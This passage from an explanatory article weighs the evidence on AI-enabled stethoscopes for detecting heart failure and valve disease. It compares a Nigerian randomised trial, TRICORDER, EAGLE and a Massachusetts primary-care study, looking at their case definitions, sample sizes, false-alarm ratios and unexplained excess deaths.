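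The team randomised 1,232 women at six hospitals, and 1,195 completed the first visit. All of them had an ordinary ECG. Women in the screening group also had recordings with the stethoscope in three positions and an AI reading of their 12-lead ECG, and all had an echocardiogram. In the control group, doctors ordered echocardiograms only when they saw a need. The main outcome was an ejection fraction below 50%, and in the screening group a case counted only if the AI had flagged the woman first.

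The stethoscope identified 24 cases among 587 women (4.1%), and usual care identified 12 among 608 (2.0%). The odds ratio was 2.12, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 4.27, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to fourfold. The AI reading of the 12-lead ECG identified 20 cases against 12 with usual care, a difference that chance could explain. At the first visit the stethoscope flagged 22 of the 23 women with a weak heart and 100 women without one, a positive predictive value of 18%.

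The Nigerian trial is better evidence than TRICORDER's matched comparison because it assigned women to screening at random. But it also guaranteed a scan to every woman the device flagged, so it shows what the device can find when follow-up is certain. In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients never had a scan. If that had happened in Nigeria, and the unscanned women had included half of the cases, screening would have found 12 cases, the same number as usual care.

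More women died in the screening group than in the other group (12 compared with 3), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (hazard ratio 4.20, interval 1.18 to 14.87). Heart disease caused 5 of the deaths in the screening group and 3 in the other. Most of the remaining deaths were from kidney failure, infections or unknown causes, and a stethoscope recording is very unlikely to have caused them. Adedinsewo and colleagues suspect that they missed more deaths in the unscreened group. Nigeria has no national death registry, so the team learned of most deaths by telephoning patients and relatives, and it had closer contact with the women it had screened. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the trial provides no evidence that finding the disease earlier saved lives.

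### Valve disease in US primary care

The murmur algorithm also did well in a study from Massachusetts. Rancier and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening*, recruited 357 people aged 50 or over (median 70) with risk factors for heart disease at three primary care sites. Each patient's own clinician listened with an ordinary stethoscope, and a study coordinator then made a recording for the AI. The AI had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 86.9%, compared with 46.2% and 95.6% for the clinicians.

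Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia points out in Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that those percentages represent 12 and 6 of just 13 patients. A result of 12 out of 13 means the true sensitivity could be as low as about 64%. Dougherty also notes that several of the researchers were current or former employees of the stethoscope's maker.

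The reference standard matters as much as the sample size. Patients counted as cases only if they had valve disease on the echocardiogram and a murmur that experts could hear on the recording. People with valve disease but no audible murmur were therefore not among the 13 cases, and missing them did not lower either method's sensitivity. The 2025 evaluation, which found a sensitivity of 39.3%, used the echocardiogram alone and included milder disease.

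The European Society of Cardiology called the loss of specificity minor. Among the 344 patients who were not cases, it raised the number of false alarms from about 15 to about 45. The device found six more people with valve disease but also led to 30 more unnecessary referrals, or five for each additional person found. Many doctors would accept that ratio when the referral is for an echocardiogram, provided the local clinic has room.

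### Why the results differ

| | TRICORDER | Nigerian trial | US valve study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the device | GPs and their colleagues, when they chose | Study teams | Study coordinators |
| Share of the group examined | At most 1.8% | All | All |
| Echocardiogram | Through the usual referral route | For every woman screened | For every patient |
| What counted as a case | Any heart failure diagnosis in the records | Ejection fraction below 50% and a positive AI result | Valve disease with an audible murmur |
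| Result | 0.94 times the usual rate of diagnosis | 2.12 times the odds of detection | Sensitivity of 92.3% against 46.2% |

The two favourable studies avoided the steps that caused problems in TRICORDER. Study staff made the recordings, and nobody had to queue for a scan. The two studies also counted a condition close to the one the algorithm detects, whereas TRICORDER counted every type of heart failure that a GP or hospital entered in the records.

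EAGLE's doctors did not have to make a recording at all, because the software read ECGs that they had already ordered.

Imperial's researchers plan to take the stethoscope to practices in Wales, south London and Sussex. Dougherty recommends building it into the record system, which would deal with the clinicians' main complaint. Dougherty also recommends using it on higher-risk patients, which would raise f, the share of future heart failure diagnoses among the people examined, and cut the proportion of false alarms.
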